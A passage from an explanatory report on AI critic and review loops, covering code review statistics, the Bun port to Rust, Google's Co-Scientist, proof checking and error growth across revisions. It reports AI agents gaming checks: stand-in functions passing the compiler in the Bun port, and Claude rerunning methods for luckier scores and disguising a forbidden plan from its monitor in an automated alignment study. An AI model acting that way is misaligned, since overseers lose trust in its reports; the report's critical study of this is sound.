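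Anthropic uses the system on nearly all its own pull requests. Before it adopted the system, 16% of pull requests received substantive review comments, and now 54% do. The system found issues in 84% of pull requests that changed more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues. It found issues in 31% of those that changed fewer than 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. Engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect.

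Anthropic's figures don't include the errors that Code Review missed, so nobody could calculate a detection rate from them.

Suppose 100 pull requests contain 40 serious bugs, with no more than one in each. One critic comments on 54 of the pull requests, identifying a serious bug in 36 and making a minor but correct remark on each of the other 18. A second critic also comments on 54, but identifies only 4 of the bugs and makes minor, correct remarks on the other 50. Engineers mark none of the comments incorrect. Both critics comment on 54% of the pull requests and have 0% of their comments marked incorrect, but the first detects 90% of the bugs and the second 10%.

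The rise from 16% to 54% shows that more pull requests receive comments, as expected after adding a reviewer that reads nearly all of them. Anthropic doesn't define "substantive". The 84% depends on how many large pull requests contain faults and how many of those faults the agents notice. The figure of under 1% measures how often comments are wrong, not how many errors the agents miss, and it may be too low. Engineers can rate each comment with buttons, and if the figure comes from those ratings, it leaves out wrong comments that engineers ignored without clicking.

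Anthropic also describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a working service. Code Review flagged it as critical, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it alone. So the system finds some serious bugs that people would miss, but this example doesn't show what share of bugs it catches.

### Tests with a known list of flaws

Researchers can measure detection if they know which flaws are in the code. The Berlin University Alliance reports a study, presented at a workshop at the ARES 2026 security conference, in which Claude Opus 4.6 found about 63% of vulnerabilities. GPT-5.4 in Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model MiniMax M2.5 each found about 48%. Focused instructions generally worked better than open-ended ones, which agrees with Cloudflare's experience. The models also reported many vulnerabilities that weren't real, and repeating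 an analysis didn't always give the same results.

Those false alarms matter because most changes contain no vulnerability. If 20 of 1,000 changes contain one, a critic that detects 63% of vulnerabilities will find about 13. If it also flags a tenth of the 980 clean changes, it raises 98 false alarms, and only about one in nine of its reports is correct. The same critic would look far more precise on a benchmark in which half the programs were vulnerable. A benchmark of code reviewers therefore needs plenty of clean code and a published false-alarm rate. Song's experiment, described earlier, reports precision as well as detection, but all ten of its programs contained planted errors.

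In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) used real conversations between developers and ChatGPT instead of planted errors. They ran security scanners over 2,315 pieces of code, checked the warnings by hand and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files. Then they asked three models to find and repair the vulnerabilities.

| Model | Vulnerabilities detected | Vulnerabilities repaired |
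|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46 of 56 (82%) | 42 (75%) |
| GPT-5 | 44 of 56 (79%) | 44 (79%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45 of 56 (80%) | 43 (77%) |

A year earlier, GPT-4o had detected 18 of 32 and repaired 17. The newer rates are well above the 63% in the ARES study, although the models are older. One likely reason is that the list of 56 contains only vulnerabilities that a scanner had flagged, and those the scanners missed may well be harder for models too.

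The models repaired nearly every flaw they detected, so finding flaws was harder than fixing them. The pattern was more extreme in Dolcetti et al. (2026), where models were very poor at detecting flawed code but substantially better at fixing it when given failed tests or potential vulnerabilities.

Of the 56 vulnerabilities, 25 were in code supplied by the developers and 31 were in code written by ChatGPT. The news site Decrypt mentioned a peer-reviewed study, probably this one, in which models did slightly better at finding and repairing flaws in human-written code. With groups this small, one extra detection raises a group's rate by 3 or 4 percentage points, so a slight difference could easily be chance. The study, which has since appeared in the journal *Empirical Software Engineering*, gives little reason to trust models less with model-written code than with human-written code.

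### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

The largest published example of a code loop is the translation of Bun from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and was written mostly in Zig. Zig programmers must release each piece of memory themselves at the right time, and mistakes had caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many programs that would use memory after releasing it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how sessions of Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May 2026, with Sumner as the only supervising engineer. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

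Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so this is a company's account of its own product.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, and agents then listed how long each piece of data in the program had to last. After a trial on three files, the loop started on all 1,448. One session translated a file, two others reviewed the translation, and a fourth applied their findings. This was fresh-session review, so the reviewers didn't see the translator's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume that the code was wrong. At the peak, 64 sessions ran at once.

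In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to a library, then released the block before the library had finished with it. The library would have kept using the released memory and then released it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer noticed the problem before the merge.

Sumner had forbidden the agents to run the compiler during translation, because it was too slow with so many sessions on one machine. After two reviewers had read every line, none of the program worked yet. The next loop went through about 16,000 compiler errors. Some agents replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, often with a long comment to justify the workaround. The compiler was the external check, and it couldn't catch this because it accepts empty functions. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and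 the agents stopped using stand-ins within hours.

Bun's existing test suite then provided a much stricter check. The suite was in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so it could test the Rust version without translation. On Linux it contained more than 60,000 tests, which made about 1.4 million comparisons. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the code when every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, after checking that the agents hadn't skipped any.

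The test suite also gave the loop a stopping rule that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The reviewers caught real bugs, but it is unclear how much they added, because Sumner didn't run the port without them and the tests might have caught some of the same bugs later. Translation is also an unusually favourable case, because the old program shows what every part of the new one should do. An author model writing a new feature has no original to work from, and often has few tests.

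By July 8, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` checks a condition and runs any code inside it in every version of the program, while Rust's `debug_assert!` and everything inside it are left out of the version that users install. One `debug_assert!` contained a call that told Bun's development server which file to reload, so the call ran when developers tested a debug version but was missing from the installed one. The same model wrote and reviewed the code, so the author and reviewers may have shared a blind spot here.

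Another regression should have been easier to catch. The Rust code set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of the original 2,048, with a comment describing the new value as a stand-in until a later phase, but it was never replaced. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The reviewers could have read the comment, and the test suite evidently contained no project large enough to exceed the limit.

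People outside the team also found problems. Two days after the merge, *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) described a report that one function could leave the program with a reference to memory it had already released. This was in code that Rust labels "safe", where such errors are supposed to be impossible. *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) lists 36 security issues that the developers patched in the week of the merge. Some of these may already have been in the Zig version, so the port may not have caused them all.

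The port also did much of what Sumner wanted. The new version fixed 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the last Zig release. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, repeated a test in which the Zig version had leaked memory until the system shut it down. The Rust version's memory use stayed flat. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the installed program.

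The port probably caused more than the 19 regressions Sumner counted. When he counted them, most Bun users could get the Rust version only as a preview. Bun has since released it to everyone as version 1.4. The following release fixed another 202 issues, but it is unclear how many of those came from the port.

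## Running the loop on analyses and hypotheses

Sumner's agents could rerun Bun's test suite after every repair and see what still failed. A researcher who asks a model for a new leukaemia drug has no such quick test. The model may name a drug that nobody has tried against the disease, explain convincingly how it would kill the cancer cells, and be wrong. A laboratory test exposes cells to the drug for three or four days, and a trial in patients takes years. A loop can finish hundreds of rounds before even the laboratory result arrives, so nearly all its revisions rest on a critic's opinion. After the loop has ended, someone picks only a few of the hypotheses to test by experiment.

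A critic with a search engine can check whether an idea is new and whether it contradicts published findings, but an idea that passes both checks can still be false.

### How Co-Scientist works

Google's Co-Scientist is a loop that produces hypotheses, and its results were later tested in the laboratory. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, 2025) built it from copies of the Gemini 2.0 model with different instructions. A scientist writes a research goal and any constraints, and the system turns them into a plan with criteria for a good hypothesis.

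A Generation agent searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses, some of them by simulating a debate among experts. A Reflection agent then critiques them. It first discards ideas with obvious flaws, then searches the literature to review the rest. In its most thorough review, it breaks a hypothesis into assumptions and sub-assumptions, checks each one separately, and decides whether a false assumption invalidates the hypothesis or can be fixed.

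A Ranking agent then runs a tournament. It compares two hypotheses at a time and picks the better one, after a debate of several turns if both rank highly and after a single comparison if they don't. The results feed an Elo rating, a method from chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1200 and gains points by winning. In the standard version of Elo, the expected chance that hypothesis *A* beats hypothesis *B* depends on their ratings *R*:

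$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A hypothesis that is 200 points ahead should therefore win about 76% of the time.

An Evolution agent revises the top-ranked hypotheses by filling gaps in their reasoning, simplifying them or combining several into one. Each revision enters the tournament as a new hypothesis and the original stays in, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea. Another agent groups similar hypotheses so that the tournament compares them with each other more often.

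Finally, a Meta-review agent looks for recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions. Suppose 90% of the reviews of a drug for a brain disease mention that it can't pass from the blood into the brain. The reviewing agents should then check for this in every later review. A Supervisor agent allocates computing time and decides when to stop.

### What the ratings measured

Gottweis and colleagues tracked the ratings of hypotheses across 203 research goals. They divided each run's hypotheses into ten groups by age, and both the best rating and the average of the top ten ratings rose from the oldest group to the newest. They saw no sign of a plateau on a harder set of 15 goals.

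But Gemini wrote, criticised and revised the hypotheses, and also judged the matches. The rise shows that later hypotheses tended to beat earlier ones when Gemini was the judge. The ratings would also have risen if the revisions had only made the hypotheses longer and Gemini's judgments favoured length. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, makes the same criticism of debate scores and tournaments in general, since they usually consist of one model grading another.

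Human experts were less impressed than the ratings would suggest. On 11 of the goals, they ranked the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 without knowing which system had produced each one. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, at 2.36, but random ranking would have given each system an average of about 2.5. Co-Scientist also got the highest marks for novelty and impact, though 11 goals are too few for firm conclusions.

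Gottweis and colleagues also tested the critic, called the Reflection agent, on difficult science questions with known answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would score the right one higher about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Access to a search engine raised this by less than one percentage point. Search was much more useful as an external check on novelty. When the agent reviewed ideas that had already been published, its average novelty score was 6.1 out of 10 without search and 2.4 with it. These tests used Gemini 2.0 Flash, and current models would probably make better critics.

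### What the laboratory found

Most of the laboratory work concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The scientists tested approved drugs for new uses, then drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease, then combinations of drugs. A separate group used small lumps of liver tissue grown from human cells to test targets for treating liver scarring.

| Experiment | Tested | Worked |
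|---|---|---|
| Approved drugs against leukaemia cells | 5 | 3 |
| Drugs with no earlier evidence against leukaemia | 3 | 1 |
| Drug combinations, first leukaemia cell line | 7 | 5, and 1 mixed result |
| Drug combinations, second leukaemia cell line | 7 | 3, and 2 mixed results |
| Targets for liver scarring | 3 | 2 |

For the combinations, "worked" means that the drugs did more together than their separate effects would predict.

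The one success without earlier evidence was the compound KIRA6. It halved growth at 10 nanomolar in one leukaemia cell line and at 180 nanomolar in non-leukaemic control cells. Gottweis and colleagues point to this 18-fold gap as a possible window for treatment. But in two of the other three leukaemia lines, halving growth took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 harmed the control cells at lower doses than it harmed those cancer cells.

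Binimetinib, one of the approved drugs, worked in cells at even lower doses. But in an earlier trial it had done little for leukaemia patients who had relapsed after many treatments. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to previously untreated patients. In a later analysis it recommended the drug for frail patients who had already had many treatments, a group uncomfortably similar to the one in the earlier trial.

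The third application involved no new experiment. A team studying antibiotic resistance had discovered how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, but hadn't yet published the finding. They gave Co-Scientist the question with a little background. In two days its top-ranked hypothesis was the one they had confirmed, that the DNA spreads by using the tails of different viruses. This is probably the best evidence that the loop can rank a true, unpublished idea first, though it is a single question, and the people who chose it already knew it had a good answer.

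Scientists intervened at the start and the end. In the leukaemia study, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours reviewing the results. For the approved drugs, oncologists read the thirty top-ranked proposals and picked five. Experts also made the final selection of the three new drugs and the three liver targets. The success rates therefore reflect the work of both Co-Scientist and the experts. All these candidates ranked near the top, so the experiments can't show whether higher-rated hypotheses are more likely to work. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) suggests a suitably modest claim, that the system generated candidates which received support in cell experiments under expert guidance.

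### Proofs that a model checks

Mathematics suits loops better than laboratory biology does, because all the evidence for a theorem is in its proof. A critic can check the proof without waiting for an experiment, although it still has to recognise a bad step.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes an open attempt to train a model to write proofs and find faults in them. The developers trained a verifier to find faults, then rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and fixing its own before it submitted a proof. A verifier rewarded for finding faults may start inventing them, so the developers added "meta-verification", a check on whether the reported faults exist. This lowered the false-alarm rate in the one-round model. As the proofs got harder, the developers used more computing time on each verdict and trained a better verifier on the verdicts, without human marking.

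The model did well on competition problems, but its verifier is still a model reading a proof. If the verifier consistently misses one kind of error, the next verifier will learn to miss it too, because it is trained on the automatic verdicts.

*AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system built from Gemini 3.1 Pro, in which agents try several approaches in parallel and must go through cycles of review. Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, tested it on the original version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. Epoch's staff entered the problems themselves, and the developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of 48 (48%), a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone had scored 19%.

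That is a large gain from arranging the same model differently, but the system also had extra tools and parallel attempts, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the review. The benchmark also scores only the final answer, so a right answer with a faulty argument would count.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a proof checker can verify. For a benchmark of open problems, Epoch AI requires a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation, because it considers an accepted proof conclusive. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture.

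OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on October 6, 2026. An unreleased model wrote them after receiving about 4,000 problems, and they cover 372 groups of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The others have only a written argument, and OpenAI warns that some may contain errors.

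The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error ruined the argument in one of them and affected the two that depended on it. It also revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, so the faulty argument presumably had no complete formal version. OpenAI says its internal audit caught the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts.

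The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that includes only the errors that somebody noticed and OpenAI acted on. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain possibly serious errors. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

He has good reason to worry, even if OpenAI's checks are strict. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems and writes 400 correct proofs and 3,600 wrong ones. A critic that approves every correct proof and detects 98% of the wrong ones would still approve 72 wrong proofs, about 15% of all the proofs it approved. Loops that produce huge numbers of candidates need to let through a far smaller share of the wrong ones than loops that produce a few, and only a formal check is likely to achieve that.

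Asking another model doesn't settle whether a result is correct. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) reports that the mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results, and it called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Someone would have to read the proof to know whether the model had found a real fault or doubted the result only because the problem was famous and unsolved.

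OpenAI used a slower alternative for an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of every result. Ten formal statements are few enough for experts to read carefully.

### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Most research has no proof checker, but some has benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce bad behaviour in small open models. Five copies of Claude worked on each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, invented facts and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). In each round, a copy read the others' results, proposed a training method and wrote a short description of it. A monitor, also Claude, read the code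 and rejected methods that broke the rules. The copy then trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score.

The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. For each benchmark,

$$\text{closed fraction} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark has closed half the gap to a perfect 1. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions closed (the *n*th root of the product of *n* fractions). Fractions of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 give 0.39. Fractions of 0.7, 0.5 and 0 have the same ordinary average but give 0, so a method can't succeed by neglecting one benchmark. A method also fails if it clearly damages the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

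On all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that Claude had never seen or been told about. The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In a series of runs on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed less than a third of the gap.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to write an idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

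Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison. Claude could see its scores and try again, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw a result. Claude's figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it is partly luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of about 3 points (one standard deviation), the best would score about 8 points above its true level. The researchers had about four ideas per failure, and the best of four would gain only about 3 points from luck. The researchers may also not have been the strongest in the field.

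Claude seems able to try many methods cheaply once people have decided how to score them. Its model usage cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Starting Claude off with a human idea made no difference to its results, but people had already built or chosen every benchmark.

A second monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts for cheating. In 26 of them, Claude reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it imitated the benchmarks' format or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor was also Claude, and it may have missed other cheating.

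Many research questions have no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on such questions could look convincing but contain systematic errors that both people and models overlook, even if nobody acted in bad faith.

### The same model without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, two research questions that had no score to improve (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The questions came from papers by human researchers that were not yet public. One was about how to control a language model's personality traits, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 of model usage and computers for experiments, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference.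 The original researchers then reviewed the results.

Claude found the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, fixed broken machines and produced two complete papers. The reviewers rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The loop's critics were several outside AI review tools and a fresh session of the model that saw only the finished paper. The fresh session never recommended acceptance, and it found most of what the human reviewers objected to.

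| Paper | The original researchers' objection | The loop's own final review |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | The traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make an easy case |
| Personality traits | The measure is weak and may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead |
| Personality traits | The training data is small and poorly justified | The finding is almost true by definition |
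| Data tables | A few failed attempts can't show that no method works | Six hand-designed statistics can't show this |
| Data tables | Nothing original beyond earlier work | Largely confirms what people already believed |
| Data tables | Irrelevant engineering detail, too little validation | Compares against its own copies of rival methods |

In these paired comments, the loop's review didn't directly raise the small training set or the irrelevant detail. More seriously, it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones and mostly called the papers a "weak reject" when the researchers saw no case for acceptance. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and Claude gave that verdict too much weight.

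Claude responded badly to the criticism it did receive. When a review criticized the foundations of a study, Claude narrowed the claims and added caveats, which made the paper more honest but less interesting with each round. It had dropped its most ambitious ideas early on, after small, weak experiments, and it never started over, although it had used less than half its model budget.

In the one-round model, this loop has a reasonable detection rate *d* and a repair rate *r* close to 0. That reverses the early experiments on self-review, where the hard part was finding the fault. A programmer can fix a crash by changing a line, but a researcher who learns that the data can't answer the question may have to throw away the study. A loop designed to improve each draft is poorly suited to discarding one.

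The loop was better at catching factual errors. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the agent in charge caught all five before the final draft.

There were only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also say that some of them were sceptical of rapid AI self-improvement beforehand. A repeat of the second study with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same faults. The results also don't show that the AI critics can tell good papers from bad ones, because both papers were bad and a critic that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive.

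### AI reviewers on papers with known faults

To test whether a critic can tell good papers from bad ones, researchers need papers whose faults they already know, and an empty paper is the simplest case. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026) mentions earlier tests on submissions to a 2024 conference, in which model reviewers sometimes praised empty papers in detail. They also preferred long papers and invented details. The models in those tests are old by now, but the results show that a fluent review doesn't prove the paper had any content.

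Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a harder test in *Beyond Imitation*. They took 257 conference papers and made 1,164 altered versions, each with one planted contradiction. A model first mapped each paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods. The researchers then placed the contradictions at different distances from the paper's main claim to separate serious faults from trivial ones. The AI review systems found more of the contradictions close to the main claim than of those further away, which is what a journal editor would want.

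Another model, OpenAI's o3, judged whether each review had found the planted fault. It almost never marked a fault as found when the paper was unaltered. But in a check of the researchers' own review system, it missed about 13% of the correct detections, so the benchmark's detection rates are probably too low. At that miss rate, a reviewer that found 60% of the faults would score about 52%.

Planted contradictions may also be easier to spot than natural errors. People who read 50 of them thought 34% didn't fit the surrounding text. Contradictions are also only one kind of fault. The two rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study had poorly chosen data and conclusions that went too far, and a paper can have both without contradicting itself. A high score on this benchmark would justify using a model to check a manuscript for consistency, but not to decide whether the study was worth doing.

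Teo and colleagues also found that the review systems remain vulnerable to papers that deliberately manipulate them. An author model that revises until such a system approves its work may exploit the same weaknesses by accident.

### What to ask before believing a result

A researcher who receives a loop's output should first ask how many attempts lie behind it. Suppose a loop analyses a survey in 20 independent ways, looking for an effect that doesn't exist. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one analysis finds a "significant" effect is

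$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

A critic that reads only the winning analysis may find nothing wrong with it, so the record of failed attempts is also part of the evidence. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish both the problems it claims its model has solved and those the model couldn't solve.

The result should then pass a test that was not used to choose it. For a survey, the test could use part of the data that was withheld from the loop. For a drug, it could be a new experiment in another laboratory that includes some low-ranked candidates to test the ranking too. For a theorem, it is a Lean proof whose opening statement an expert has read.

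Someone who knows the field needs to check separately whether a result is new. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. On the website that listed the problems, "open" meant only that the site's owner didn't know of a solution.

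It also helps to read the critic's objections next to the revisions. If the critic said the data was unsuitable and the author model only added a sentence admitting it, the objection still stands. A new dataset or a better experiment would answer it. If most of the revisions only add caveats, the researcher should probably treat the output as a list of ideas and start the study again.

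## How errors grow when models revise each other's work

When a critic objects to one paragraph of a report, the author model may rewrite the whole page and change a correct figure in the next paragraph. The critic checks whether the revision answers its objection and may never look at the figure. The one-round model leaves out such errors, but real work has many parts and can get worse even if the author model answers every objection well.

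### Small losses over many handovers

Suppose a document contains 1,000 facts, and each revision spoils 1% of those that are still correct. After twenty revisions, the number of correct facts left is

$$1000 \times 0.99^{20} \approx 818$$

Nearly a fifth of the facts are now wrong, although anyone who compared two successive versions would have found at most ten new errors.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this kind of loss for 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and sheet music. The models did editing tasks that a second edit could reverse. In one task, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, and a new session then merges the files back in date order. If neither session makes a mistake, the result matches the original, so the original serves as the reference answer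 and nobody has to write one.

Each test ran ten of these round trips, or 20 handovers. Software written for each type of document compared the result with the original. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g does not change it. The table shows the three best models. A large loss is a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip.

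| Model | Content preserved after 2 handovers | After 20 handovers | Runs with at least one large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |

On average, the 19 models lost about half the content. Gemini's result is equivalent to losing about 1.1% per handover, so the example's 1% is a realistic average for the best model tested.

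Models completed some round trips almost perfectly, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These large losses account for about 80% of the total damage. An operator who inspects three handovers and finds nothing wrong may still have missed a large loss in another.

Programmers may underestimate the problem, because 17 of the 19 models preserved Python programs almost perfectly. Gemini, the best model overall, preserved at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

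The experiment had no critic, and a critic might have noticed some of the large losses. Most revisions in a loop are smaller than splitting a ledger and merging it again, so a loop should lose less per round. Newer models probably do better, since scores for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4 in 16 months.

An operator can look for changes in parts of the document that the critic never mentioned. Counting entries isn't enough, because the best models seldom deleted content and more often left errors in the entries they kept. Asking a model to compare the two versions is also unreliable. When Laban and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.4, its ratings explained at most a quarter of the variation in their software's scores. A program that lists every changed number and name outside the parts the critic mentioned would be a better check.

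After 20 handovers, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9% of those of about 10,000. Removing irrelevant files from the conversation raised its score in the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%. Giving it tools for editing files and running code lowered the score to 68.3%, partly because it still wrote out many files itself. The tools were basic, and a better system might make better use of them. An operator could have a program make only the requested replacement and leave the rest of the document unchanged, but the experiment didn't test this.

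### Security that nobody is checking

If a programmer asks for a faster program, the author model may remove a check that stops the program from writing past the end of a block of memory. The program gets faster and still passes its tests if none of them triggers such a write.

*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o revised code repeatedly, with nobody correcting it between revisions. The experiment started with ten programs in C and Java in which neither scanning tools nor experts had found a vulnerability. GPT-4o revised each program ten times in a row for each of four kinds of request, which produced 400 versions.

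The early versions averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities, and the last three averaged 6.2. Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% over five revisions. The original programs had none, so that increase must be measured from an early revision.

| Request | Different vulnerabilities found | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 |
| "Improve" it | 67 | 14 |
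| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

GPT-4o introduced vulnerabilities even when asked to improve security. It sometimes replaced a standard encryption function with its own version, or added layers of protection that didn't work together.

GPT-4o is an old model, and this test was harsh because the model had to keep revising whether or not the program needed it. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment that included newer models. It used 24 programs in Python and Java, ten revisions and four kinds of request. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the sequences ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. For the newer models, the paper counts only serious vulnerabilities, which increased in 10.5% of sequences with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. Because the counting rules differ, we can't tell how much of the improvement is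 real. But the average number of serious vulnerabilities per program hardly changed with the newer models, so security declined much less than Shukla and colleagues found.

A separate model, Claude Opus 4.5, also looked for reliability problems, such as unfinished functions. It found more at the end than at the start in 42.5% to 52.5% of sequences. This is weak evidence that problems increased, because a reviewer whose counts varied at random would also report an increase in nearly half of sequences. For two of the three models, the average number of problems fell.

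A loop can improve security if it checks for security. In *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026), Agyekum and Santos studied loops that wrote Terraform code, which describes the servers and storage a company rents. After each round, a scanner called Checkov tested the security settings, and the model received a list of failures. The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% in the first drafts to 83.4% after four rounds, then fell to 82.6% after the fifth. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) reports a similar gain, from 70.7% to 79.4%, over three rounds aimed at security. Later rounds occasionally undid earlier repairs.

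Some Terraform repairs also broke settings that had been correct. In 13.8% of the runs, at least one check passed in one round and failed in the next. The figure is 3.3% under a stricter count, but that count misses some real damage. For example, if two storage areas are encrypted and a revision leaves only one encrypted, the stricter count records no loss because the encryption check still passes for one of them. The 13.8% figure includes some checks that had already failed for another part of the system, so the true rate for these settings is probably between the two. The runs also used old models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large.

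Maintainability can decline in the same way, even with much newer models. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), 15 models wrote programs and then extended them in several steps. The share of the code's complexity concentrated in a few overcomplicated functions rose in 77% of the runs, compared with 53% of the human projects studied. With GPT-5.5, an instruction to avoid bad style cut the average share from 49% to 21%. Across the models, such instructions improved the initial code but did little to slow its decline.

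Shukla and colleagues found that a 10% increase in code complexity was associated with about 14% more vulnerabilities. Existing flaws can also spread. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), agents did identical tasks alongside secure or insecure existing code, and they copied the insecure patterns into their new code. They often recognised these flaws when asked to review the result, so a security-focused review is worth running even with the same model.

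A rapid rise in complexity is one warning sign, and a large rewrite after a small request may be another. In the Terraform study, revisions that broke a security setting changed 140 lines on average, versus 54 for other revisions. But Chen and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much code changed and how much security was lost, so a large rewrite is only a reason to look more closely.

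The best-tested remedy is to list a program's protections and reject any revision that removes one. Chen and colleagues wrote software that searches the code for safeguards such as input validation and permission checks. It accepts a revision only if the safeguards are still there, the tests pass, a security scanner finds nothing new and the change isn't too large. Without this protection, the number of hidden security problems Claude Opus 4.5 found increased in 12.5% of GPT-5-Nano's revision sequences. With the full system, that fell to 2.1%, or about 2 sequences in 96 instead of 12. But the system completed only 77% of the requested changes, while the unprotected model completed all of them.

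### Agreement on a wrong answer

An author model may abandon a correct answer because the critic objects to it. The critic may withdraw a correct objection because the author model defends its work confidently. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) calls both sycophancy, meaning agreement that puts harmony ahead of the model's task.

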